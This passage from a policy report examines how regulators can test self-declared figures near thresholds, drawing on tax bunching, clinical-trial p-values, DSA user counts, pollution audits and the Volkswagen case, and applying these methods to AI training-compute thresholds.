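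Only the third explanation fits both ratios. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez presented this as a way to rule out explanations, not to estimate how much each contributed, so some firms may still have turned away business. Another possibility is that more labour-intensive firms stayed above the line because hiding revenue is harder when any of many employees might report it. The researchers rejected this because firms in sectors with larger workforces did not bunch less. That is reasonable evidence, but a comparison between sectors can miss differences between firms in the same sector.

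Reported profits support the same conclusion. Taxable profit averaged about 5% of revenue below the €6 million threshold and 6% above it. This difference persisted far from the threshold, where bunching cannot explain it. Closer monitoring apparently made firms declare more in general.

The same approach could work for other declarations if a firm also reports a second figure that real change and misreporting would move in different directions.

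### British VAT and American charities

In the UK, a business has to register for value-added tax (VAT) when its turnover passes a threshold, which was £85,000 in 2019/20. Rosenbaum's *The VAT cliff edge* reports official figures for that year showing 4,445 construction businesses with turnovers between £84,000 and £85,000, but only 1,425 in the next £1,000 band. It is hard to think of an honest reason for a drop of two-thirds at exactly that point.

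Yet Liu, Lockwood and colleagues, in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, used British tax records from 2004 to 2014 and found that almost half of the firms below the VAT threshold had registered voluntarily. A registered firm can reclaim the VAT on its purchases, and its business customers can reclaim the VAT it charges them. Registration therefore suits firms that buy a lot and sell to other businesses. It is a burden for firms that sell mainly to consumers, so the theory predicts that these firms will bunch. A researcher can sharpen the test by predicting which firms would benefit from staying below a threshold, then checking whether the bunching comes from them.

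Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether bunching firms hide sales or do less business. An earlier version of the same project, Liu and Lockwood's *VAT notches, voluntary registration and bunching* (2016), reported suggestive evidence that firms understated their sales. But Liu, Lockwood and Tam's *Small Firm Growth and the VAT Threshold* (2024) found that both turnover and costs grew more slowly near the threshold. Turnover growth slowed by up to two percentage points a year, compared with average growth of seven percent. A firm that hides sales still has the costs of making them, and has a reason to report those costs because they reduce its tax on profits. Slower growth in both figures therefore suggests that the firms were doing less business. According to the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *Is the VAT threshold in the UK too high?*, owners may turn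 down work, stop advertising or ask customers to buy the materials themselves. When customers buy the materials, a builder's turnover falls even if the amount of building work stays the same.

Until 2008, American charities with annual receipts above $100,000 had to file the tax authority's Form 990 instead of a simpler version. The threshold affected only reporting. Official estimates were that the full form took 260 hours to complete and the short one 164. Marx (2012), in *Regulatory Hurdles and Growth of Charitable Organizations*, estimated that the average charity near the threshold reduced its reported income by $600 to $1,000 to avoid the longer form.

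The gap above the threshold was larger than the excess below it, so some charities had disappeared from the data. Marx traced this to charities that failed to file on time, or at all, when they first had to provide more information. Others seem to have delayed income until the following year. But the share of charities that grew past $100,000 was lower over the long run, which delay alone cannot explain. Charities that had already filed the full form showed no sign of shrinking to avoid filing it again, apparently because the main burden had been setting up the necessary records the first time.

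Bunching shows that people responded to a threshold, but not how. A histogram would look broadly similar in all of these cases, with too many reports on one side of the line and too few on the other. Yet Spanish firms mostly misreported, British firms seem mostly to have held back, and American charities responded in several ways at once.

The size of the spike is at best a hint about its cause. *Tax Evasion, Efficiency, and Bunching in the Presence of Enforcement Notches* (Hungerman, 2021) quotes a survey in which Kleven found that bunching can be large where people can evade or avoid a tax and is very small where they would have to change what they earn. This general tendency is useful, but the British evidence on costs shows why it cannot establish the cause in an individual case.

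### The distribution that nobody observes

A more basic objection is that the smooth curve is an assumption about what would have happened without the threshold. The worked example assumes 100 firms per bin. Suppose instead that, for reasons unrelated to the threshold, the five bins would have held 115, 130, 80, 80 and 95 firms. The excess is then 15 + 30 = 45, and the gap is 20 + 15 + 10 = 45. The observed counts are the same and the excess still equals the gap, but the response is half as large.

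Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, proved a general version of this point. The amount of bunching depends on how far people are willing to move and on how many people would have been near the threshold anyway. As a rough formula:

excess = firms per euro of revenue without the threshold × distance moved in euros

The researcher observes only the excess, which is not enough to determine both how responsive people are and how their preferences are distributed. Blomquist and colleagues showed that when the tax rate above a threshold rises on additional income only, any positive level of responsiveness can reproduce the data exactly, given a suitable smooth distribution of preferences. In their example, three levels of responsiveness, the highest four times the lowest, all produced the same distribution of incomes. Bunching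 at a notch has the same problem. The width of the empty region above the notch can help, but only if the researcher assumes a particular mathematical form for people's preferences.

The proof is about the size of the response, not whether there is one. If many people report exactly the threshold value and the underlying distribution is smooth, we can still conclude that at least some of them are responding to the threshold. This is harder to establish in practice because real bunching is usually spread over several bins, as it was in Spain, and an ordinary hump in the distribution could look similar.

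Researchers often defend the curve by fitting it in different ways. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez varied the window and the polynomial, and their estimate of the average response stayed between €89,000 and €108,000, so the result does not depend on one arbitrary choice. But this does not answer Blomquist and colleagues, because every curve assumes that the true distribution is smooth across the gap. A better answer is to replace the assumed curve with something researchers can observe.

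Ordinary bunching tests treat each year's reports as a new sample. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, pointed out that this can distort the curve. A charity that holds down its income this year will probably have a lower income next year too, so after several years the threshold affects the distribution far outside the window. Marx instead followed charities over time and looked for a disturbance in the growth rates of those approaching $100,000, compared with those starting from other income levels. He found that the standard method had overstated bunching by a factor of two or three. His method still assumes that growth would otherwise have followed a smooth pattern, but this is easier to believe when similar charities elsewhere in the distribution do follow one.

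A study of Pakistani companies in Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* compared firms with different thresholds and also examined what happened when the threshold moved. The companies owed 35% of their profits or 0.5% of their turnover, whichever was greater. The switching point, where the two amounts are equal, was a profit of 1.43% of turnover. Companies bunched around it, with an excess of 4.44 times the expected height of a bin. Companies that paid a lower rate on profits had a different switching point, so their reports provided a comparison at 1.43%. In 2008, when the turnover tax did not apply, the excess fell to 0.02. By 2010 the turnover tax was back at a rate of 1%, which put the switching point at 2.86%, and an excess of 2.05 appeared there.

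An accidental hump in the distribution would not have vanished and then reappeared at the new switching point. The design also revealed what kind of response it was. Switching from one tax to the other hardly changed a company's reward for producing more, so a company had little reason to change its actual output. The study derived the following approximation for the effect of real production on the profit margin:

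change in profit margin ≈ (turnover tax rate² ÷ profit tax rate) × responsiveness of output

If a 1% fall in the reward for producing reduced output by 1%, firms' profit margins would shift by 0.005² ÷ 0.35, or about 0.007 percentage points. The observed bunching implied a shift of almost one percentage point, more than 100 times as much. Changes in real production could not plausibly explain that, so most of it had to be misreported costs. The published version, *Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity* (Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2015), estimated that turnover taxes reduced evasion by up to 60–70% of corporate income.

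Kleven and Waseem had a similar opportunity when Pakistan replaced the notches for wage earners in 2008. The bunching at the old thresholds disappeared, except possibly for a small remainder at 500,000 rupees. That threshold still mattered because many wage earners below it did not have to file a return.

Moving a threshold is the most convincing of these checks, and the critics accept the principle. Blomquist and Newey showed that changes in the tax schedule can identify the size of the response, as long as people's preferences stay the same. But such changes do not always reveal whether firms altered their actual business or only what they reported. Pakistan later raised its VAT threshold from 5 million to 10 million rupees, and *Size-Based Policies and Firm Growth* (Bashir, Farooq and colleagues, 2024) found that firms held back by the old threshold then reported about 38% more revenue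 and 21% more costs. The rise in costs suggests real growth, but some of the additional revenue could be from sales that the firms had already been making and not declaring.

### Statistical significance in clinical trials

Drug companies want their trial results to cross the threshold for statistical significance. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value, the probability of seeing a result at least as strong if the drug had no effect, is below 5%. A significant result in a phase III trial, the large final test before approval, can be worth a lot of money. A company that manipulated its analysis would have the most to gain when the honest p-value was just above 5%.

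Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results across phases*, looked for bunching below the significance threshold in the p-values for the main outcomes of phase II and phase III drug trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry. A registry is a better source than journals, which tend to publish successes and would show a surplus of significant results even if every company were honest.

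They found no spike in results that had only just reached significance. They then tested whether the distribution jumps at the threshold itself. This test compares only the heights immediately on either side, so it does not need a curve across a wide window. They found a jump in one group, the phase III trials of smaller drug companies.

The researchers also found that a larger share of results was significant in phase III, where the financial incentive to manipulate results is strongest, than in phase II. Such a rise can occur without manipulation, because companies do not take every drug into phase III. Suppose they test 100 drugs in phase II, of which 40 work. If trials give significant results for 80% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't, 32 + 3 = 35 results will be significant. If the companies take only those 35 drugs into phase III and the trials are equally accurate,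 about 26 will be significant again. The share of significant results will have risen from 35% to about 74%.

Adda, Decker and Ottaviani called this selective continuation and measured it by linking phase II trials to the phase III trials that followed. Good early results made a company more likely to continue. Selective continuation explained almost all of the additional significant results in phase III for large drug companies, but only part of them for smaller companies.

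The links between trials limit suspicion to smaller companies, which also showed the jump at the 5% line; without them, an investigator would have had reason to suspect large companies too. Some small companies may have tampered with an analysis or withheld a disappointing result, but they may also have chosen which drugs to continue based on information that the phase II p-values do not capture, so the unexplained part is not a measure of fraud.

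## Testing training-compute and user-number declarations

Training compute looks well suited to a bunching test, except that the sample is small. Compute is a single number, the duties start abruptly at a known value, and a developer can choose how large a model to train. But the tax studies used hundreds of thousands of returns, while only a few dozen known models have come near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and even fewer have reached the American states' threshold of 10^26.

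### How many models are near the lines

The best public count comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. It lists 33 publicly known models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The list stops in mid-2025, so it omits almost a year and a half of releases. Sorted by size, Epoch AI's estimates look like this:

| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Models |
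|---|---|
| 1 to 2 × 10^25 | 9 |
| 2 to 4 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 4 to 8 × 10^25 | 4 |
| More than 10^26 | 2 |
| Above 10^25, but no figure | 8 |

Epoch AI also found 22 models that are probably below 10^25 FLOP, though it could not rule out that they exceed it. The table shows no obvious gap just above this threshold, but that is little evidence of how developers respond to the law, because the EU's duties for models above the threshold began in August 2025, after the list ends.

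The two models above 10^26 are Claude Opus 4, for which the figure is speculative, and Grok-3. An overview by Epoch AI also lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. That overview links to polling data from July 2026, a year after Grok 4 came out. It seems more likely that developers stopped publishing the details outsiders need to estimate training compute than that nobody trained a larger model in that year.

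Missing figures were already common before that. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable base models for 2023, only 44 of which had known training compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that leading developers are disclosing less.

Official data would be better, but secondary reports conflict on whether the European Commission has published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires. The article also lets the Commission protect trade secrets and other confidential information when it publishes the list. The Commission says in its FAQ on the Act that its AI Office has received information from providers since August 2025 and has held compliance talks with them.

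Even a complete list would not be enough for a bunching test. The test depends on counting the models just below the threshold, but the list would contain only models above it, and providers have no duty to notify the Commission of those below. The Commission could still ask providers for the figures. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules.

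### How outsiders estimate compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods for models whose developers don't report their compute. The preferred one counts operations. For most language models, a good approximation is:

compute = 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data

The examples here are tokens, or word fragments. A model with 300 billion parameters that reads 5.5 trillion tokens once needs 9.9 × 10^24 operations, which is just under the EU's threshold, and another 100 billion tokens would take it over.

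If the size of the model or dataset is unknown, Epoch AI can start from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. It is typically 30–50% for large runs, so an outsider who knows everything else can still be wrong about training compute by a factor of 1.7. Utilization can also fall outside that range. In *Thomson* (2026), the developers calculated their models' training compute for the purposes of the AI Act and measured utilization of 85% in one stage. The total for their larger model was 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.2 times what they would have got by assuming 30% throughout. The model was far below the threshold either way, but a difference of that size would have affected the classification of a model near it.

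In the last method, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, leaving each out of the fit in turn, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Two of these models were slightly below the EU's threshold, at 6.3 and 7.9 × 10^24. The method put them above it, at 2.0 and 1.5 × 10^25, so an investigator relying on these estimates would have suspected two honest declarations.

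Epoch AI assigns each record in its database to one of three confidence levels. It expects 90% of the true values to lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate for the best records, 10 for the middle group and 31 for the speculative ones. To seriously contradict a declaration of "below 10^25", an estimate has to exceed 3 × 10^25 with a margin of 3, or 10^26 with a margin of 10.

Developers and outsiders may also count different things in good faith. Epoch AI counts a multiplication combined with an addition as two operations, while some sources count it as one, which halves the total. Epoch AI also includes the compute that went into any pretrained model used as a component. A firm also has to decide where research stops and training begins. In a comparison of OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI found that final training runs used only a minority of each company's research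 and development compute. A firm that runs many experiments before its final run could therefore count or leave out a lot of compute.

### The small-sample problem

Suppose that, without the threshold, we would expect four models between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Even if no developer reacts to the law, the actual number will vary by chance. If the models are independent of one another, the probability of finding k of them follows the Poisson distribution:

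P(k) = e^(−4) × 4^k ÷ k!

Eight or more models would turn up by chance 5.1% of the time, which is just too often for a test that allows 5% false alarms. The test therefore needs nine, which happens by chance 2.1% of the time. Now suppose that developers do react and the true expected number doubles to eight. There would be nine or more models only 41% of the time, so the test would usually miss the response. Larger samples do much better:

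| Models expected without a response | Number needed for a 5% test | Chance of detecting a true doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 41% |
| 10 | 16 | 84% |
| 25 | 34 | 99% |

A doubling is also a very large response. If the expected number rose from four to six, the test would detect the increase only 15% of the time.

These figures all assume that the researcher knows each model's compute exactly. If instead 90% of estimates are within a factor of three of the truth, as in Epoch AI's best group, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model in the middle of the band below the line has only a 40% chance of being placed in that band.

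The effect on the test is worse than one would expect from that number. Suppose four developers trained smaller models to avoid the EU's duties, when they would otherwise have trained models in the next band up (10^25 to 2 × 10^25). Their models add only 1.6 to the estimated count in the band below the line, because the estimates place the other 2.4 elsewhere. But if the developers had not reacted, the estimates would have wrongly placed about one of their four models in the lower band anyway. So the visible surplus is about 0.6 of a model rather than four, and the chance of detecting it falls from 41% to about 5%. If the estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, the chance would be about 11%.

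Outside estimates also can't identify false declarations on their own, because they try to measure the compute a model really used. If developers trained smaller models to stay below the threshold, accurate estimates would bunch just under it even though the declarations were true. Bunching caused by understated compute would appear in the declared figures but not in accurate estimates. Some of Epoch AI's estimates rely on parameter counts and dataset sizes that the developer supplied, so misreporting those would distort the estimates too. A regulator looking for false declarations therefore needs the declared figures first, and can then compare them with estimates or records.

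### Innocent reasons for clustering

A surplus below the line could also have nothing to do with the law. Suppose a company rents 4,000 Nvidia B200 chips for 30 days. The peak speed that *Thomson* uses for this chip is 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilization, the run comes to 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 7% below the EU's line. The company may simply have chosen a round number of chips and a month of training. If several companies with similar budgets do the same, their models will cluster just below the line.

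Model families cause clusters too. Developers often build several versions of a model on one expensive training run. For example, Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. A researcher who counted every version separately could mistake one decision for five or six. Even separate runs by the same developer are not fully independent, since they may use the same chips and follow the same plan.

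Efficiency gains are harder to deal with because they can move models below the compute threshold. A developer that finds a better training method can get the same performance with less compute, so a model that would have needed 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP one year may need 8 × 10^24 the next. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, companies spend a lot of compute on experiments to find the best method before they commit to a long training run.

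Researchers could separate some of these explanations with the checks that worked on tax data. Clusters caused by hardware budgets should also appear at other values and drift upwards as chips get faster, while clusters caused by the law should stay at the threshold. A change in the threshold, which Article 51(3) of the AI Act allows the Commission to make, would be the most useful test. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 and a cluster at 10^25 then disappeared and formed again below the new threshold, hardware budgets would be a poor explanation.

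### When there might be enough models

In 2025, forecasters expected the number of large models to grow quickly. Epoch AI's central projection was about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its conservative scenario gave 61 for 2030 and its aggressive one 528. Other researchers forecast a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP (45 to 148).

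The test depends on how many models will be just below a line. Subtracting one median from the other leaves roughly 84 models between 10^25 and 10^26. A factor of ten contains 3.3 doublings, so if the models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 25 will be between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26. With exact compute figures, that would be enough to detect a doubling of that number almost every time, and a 50% surplus roughly seven times in ten. A bunching test at the American line could therefore become feasible around 2028, at least for a regulator that can demand records.

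Outsiders would still struggle to detect a surplus. If their estimates were accurate to within a factor of three, a doubling from 25 to 50 models would appear as a surplus of about four, and the test would detect it less than a fifth of the time. The 25 models might also come from only about ten developers, which would make the effective sample smaller.

The prospects are different at the 10^25 FLOP threshold. More models will cross it, but the largest developers passed it long ago. Grok 4 used about 50 times as much compute, and no plausible reduction would bring a model of that size below the threshold. Only smaller developers, or large ones releasing small models, can realistically choose which side of it to land on. Outside datasets also cover models near a threshold less completely as the largest models move further above it. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2025,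 but only 156 of them were important enough for the dataset behind its projections.

### Compute without capability

By the time the sample is large enough, the training-compute threshold may be a less reliable guide to which models are dangerous, because developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute when it runs, for instance by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that neither the AI Act nor the American executive order that preceded the state laws attached any duty to this inference compute. In its illustration, a capability that normally requires 10^26 FLOP of training needs only 10^24 when the developer compensates with more inference compute. It also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified three other ways to produce a highly capable model below a training threshold: fine-tuning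 a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an already trained model.

More compute doesn't guarantee a better model either. Transformer notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

Because developers can shift compute from training to inference, an honest declaration of training compute is less informative and a suspicious one is harder to interpret. A developer that makes this shift may be trying to avoid being covered by the law, but it may also have found that inference is a cheaper way to improve its product.

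*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommended that governments be ready to replace a threshold's metric as well as its numerical value. SB 53's yearly review of definitions leaves room for such changes and must also consider whether outsiders can verify the definitions.

Training compute could do better on that criterion if developers also had to report chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. A cloud provider's invoices could confirm chip-hours, whereas usually only the developer knows the utilization. For example, the larger model in *Thomson* would have used 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP even if its chips had run at full speed throughout, so we can tell it was below 10^25 without trusting the utilization figures. For the company with 4,000 rented chips, the same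 calculation gives a maximum of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, so the company would have to produce its utilization records.

### User numbers under the Digital Services Act

The EU has more experience with thresholds based on user numbers. Under its Digital Services Act (DSA), an online platform with at least 45 million average monthly active users in the EU can become a "very large online platform". Such a platform must assess systemic risks, undergo independent audits, publish a repository of its advertisements and give researchers access to data (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining VLOP*). Platforms count their own users, but unlike the AI Act, the DSA requires them to publish their numbers every six months even if they are below the threshold, so outsiders can see those declarations too.

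Telegram became the best-known borderline case. It declared 41 million EU users for the six months to February 2024, as Silicon UK's *EU Eyes Telegram User Numbers As It Nears Regulatory Threshold* reports. When its next declaration was due that August, Telegram gave no number and said only that it had "significantly fewer than 45 million" users, according to Mezha.Media (2024). Officials considered the missing figure a breach of the DSA in itself.

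The Commission could check Telegram's user number for itself. Its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, began a technical investigation of the true number, and a spokesperson said that the Commission had its own systems and calculations for checking user data. BNN Bloomberg's *EU builds case to place Telegram under stricter content scrutiny* (2024) reports that officials also used data from several web-traffic firms. One firm, Similarweb, estimated that Telegram had an average of 50.7 million monthly users on Android phones in just seven of the EU's 27 countries between February and July 2024.

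Similarweb's data don't settle the matter, because the DSA's threshold applies to online platforms and private messaging does not count. Telegram offers private chats and public channels, which can broadcast to large audiences. Someone who uses Telegram only to write to relatives is therefore an active user in Similarweb's data but not necessarily under the DSA. According to heise online's *EU examines stricter classification of Telegram*, the Commission discussed with the company how to define the service, and examined how the company counted users as well as the total.

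In February 2025, a year after the 41 million declaration, Virkkunen (2025), the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, told the European Parliament that Telegram was still not designated as a very large platform. She said that the Commission monitors the market and looks closely at platforms with growing user numbers. Telegram may have understated its figure or honestly counted only the users of its public features. The traffic data could not distinguish between these explanations because it did not separate users of those features from other users.

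The Commission has since applied this distinction to WhatsApp, a competitor of Telegram. It designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because of its Channels feature, which lets users broadcast to large audiences (Lacourt, 2026, *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA*). WhatsApp's private messages remained outside the designation. This gives regulators a precedent for counting the users of a mixed service and makes it harder for Telegram to claim that the rule is ambiguous.

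The Commission has sometimes rejected a declaration outright. In 2023, Pornhub declared about 33 million EU users, well below the threshold for designation. That December, after its own investigations, the Commission designated it anyway, along with two other adult sites, Stripchat and XVideos. A video site has no large private-messaging service to exclude, so there was less room for honest disagreement about which visitors counted. Counting people who visit without an account is still difficult, though, and the designation alone does not prove that Pornhub knew its number was too low.

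Other companies have declared user numbers above the threshold. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT had declared 159.1 million EU users, Reddit 57.2 million and Roblox 46.6 million (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). Roblox was less than 4% above the threshold and could probably have stayed below it by counting slightly more strictly, but it declared the higher number.

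For training compute, the Commission already has some of the same expertise. The Joint Research Centre (2025) convened a group of outside experts to help classify AI models, and one of their six reports dealt with compute thresholds. But the Commission has no equivalent of Similarweb that routinely measures training compute without the developer's help. Telegram's case suggests that the Commission should set the counting rules before it collects the figures, and ask developers for the components of each total. If a declaration listed the compute for pretraining, fine-tuning, reused models and discarded runs separately, the Commission could recalculate the total under its own definition.

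## How outside measurement exposed false emissions declarations

A regulator that doubts a declared figure can have someone else measure the same thing. This was difficult with Telegram's user count because the traffic data mixed two kinds of user. Pollution is easier to check, since an instrument in a chimney or exhaust pipe can record it directly. Measuring everything twice would be expensive, so the usual method is to re-measure a sample and study the gap:

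gap = outside measurement − declared value

As in the earlier example of firms A and B, a single gap could come from shading, an honest reading of the rule, or error on either side. Many gaps are more informative because the researcher can see how they vary between firms and with distance from the limit.

Suppose factories may emit at most 150 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of air. Three kinds of inspector would report the same three factories differently:

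| True value | Instrument reads 20% low | Inspector shades narrow failures | Inspector invents a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 48 | 60 | 140 |
| 160 | 128 | 145 | 140 |
| 300 | 240 | 300 | 140 |

A faulty instrument makes declared emissions differ from outside measurements at every factory, including those far from the limit. Shading, or understating emissions to pass, creates a difference only at factories that would otherwise narrowly fail. When an inspector invents the figures, the declaration understates emissions most at the dirtiest factory and overstates them at the cleanest.

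### Factories that paid their own auditors

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required audits of the plants with the greatest potential to pollute since 1996. For the plants in the study below, a private auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper. An auditor could lose its certification for a false report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

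Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how well third-party audits worked in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers sent staff from engineering colleges on unannounced visits to measure the same pollutants at the same points in the plants. For dust from boiler chimneys, where the limit was 150 milligrams, auditors had placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the colleges found 59%.

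The auditors' readings clustered below the limit, which could have had two innocent explanations. Plants might have spent just enough on pollution control to pass, or officials might have set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet. But the true emissions did not cluster below the limit, as they would have in either case.

The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Shading cannot explain this, since no plant gains from looking dirtier than it is. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to report a narrow pass by default than to document a very low reading properly.

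All of these readings come from plants under the ordinary system, near the end of a two-year experiment. At its start, the researchers had changed the system for about half of the 473 plants, chosen at random. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- The colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
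- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

By the end of the second year, the results across eight air and water pollutants were approximately as follows:

| Plants | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | Difference |
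|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform removed about 80% of the false passes, but auditors still reported 39% of dust readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the re-measurements.

The result is much stronger because some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at reformed plants than at ordinary ones. Its equipment and its understanding of the rules were presumably the same at both, so the difference must come mostly from incentives. In the earlier model, comparing the two kinds of plant cancels out the honest reading (b) and leaves the shading (m).

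The reformed plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made the cuts and most of them remained above it. Accurate readings led these plants to cut pollution because the Board was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant emitted over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half.

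The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for false readings. It depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They also tested the reform as a single package, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

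The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, against benefits tentatively estimated at $7,300. Even so, Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which the audited firm did not hire the auditor directly. AI developers in Illinois will also hire their own auditors when audits begin there in 2028. The ban on auditors having a financial interest in the developer is sensible but may not be enough, since emissions reports in Gujarat were false despite safeguards on paper.

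### The road tests that caught Volkswagen

The best-known false declaration about emissions was discovered almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), so it planned to test European-style diesels sold in the United States, where the standard was stricter. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the West Virginia University team that did the work, dates the request for proposals to November 2012. The award was small, at about $69,000 according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

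ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes how a team fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on set routes in California. One car also covered nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars were also tested in the California regulator's laboratory, so the team could compare each car's emissions on the road and in the laboratory.

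Two of the cars were Volkswagens. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that, on the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times as much NOx as the US standard allowed and the other 5 to 20 times as much. The third was a BMW X5, and CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014* reports that its average emissions were at or below the standard. One BMW is a small control group, but it showed that a diesel could meet the standard on real roads, so hills and traffic were unlikely to explain emissions 15 times the standard.

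The cause was a defeat device, software that recognises an official test and fully runs the pollution controls only during that test. The road measurements alone could not establish this. ICCT lists several other reasons why diesels emit more on the road than in the laboratory, including engine calibration, broken equipment, poor maintenance, tampering by owners and weak test procedures. Because only two Volkswagens were measured, a fault in one of them would have been a reasonable first guess.

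Ruling out other explanations took more than a year. The team presented its findings in San Diego in spring 2014 to an audience that included US Environmental Protection Agency staff, and submitted its final report that May. The agency began its own testing. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December, but its engineers did not admit to the defeat device until 3 September 2015.

Outside measurement also let regulators check whether the repair worked after Volkswagen's confession, without relying on the company's word. Bishop's *On-Road NOx Emissions Evaluation of the Repair Effectiveness* reports roadside measurements of the recalled cars. Their NOx emissions per unit of fuel were 83% lower than those of the cars before repair, and 91% lower among cars with the full repair.

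### A gap shared by every carmaker

Volkswagen stood out because another car passed the same road test. For carbon dioxide (CO2), however, which depends directly on fuel use, cars of every large make emit more than their official value. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) report in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* that the gap in Europe grew from 4% of the official value for cars registered in 2001 to around 37% for those registered in 2016.

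In 2017 the EU began to replace its laboratory test with a more realistic one. Drivers' fuel records on the German website Spritmonitor.de show that cars registered in 2018 used 30% more fuel than the official figures from the old test and about 8% more than those from the new one. Since the cars' actual fuel use was the same in both comparisons, most of the gap had come from the old test, including whatever carmakers had done to exploit it.

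New cars in the EU have had to carry fuel monitors since 2021. Using data from about 8 million cars, Díaz and colleagues found that the gap, excluding plug-in hybrids, rose from 18% for cars registered in 2021 to 19% for those registered in 2023. The drivers' records showed a smaller gap of 11% to 12%. One likely reason is that these records come mostly from private cars, and company cars tend to have larger gaps.

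Carmakers collected all of the monitor data in that study, so it isn't fully an outside measurement. However, they have to demonstrate that the monitors are accurate, and the monitors showed a larger gap than the drivers' own records, which would be unlikely if carmakers had manipulated the results to look better.

The gap is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel. Those registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official value, mainly because the official calculation assumes that people drive on electricity more often than they do. Every make with enough data had a gap of more than 150%, as one would expect if the fault lies in a formula they all use. According to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*, plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams of CO2 per kilometre against an official 24. Carmakers want the EU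 to cancel a correction to the formula that is planned for 2027. They benefit from the lenient rule without having to falsify anything, so they have an interest in keeping it.

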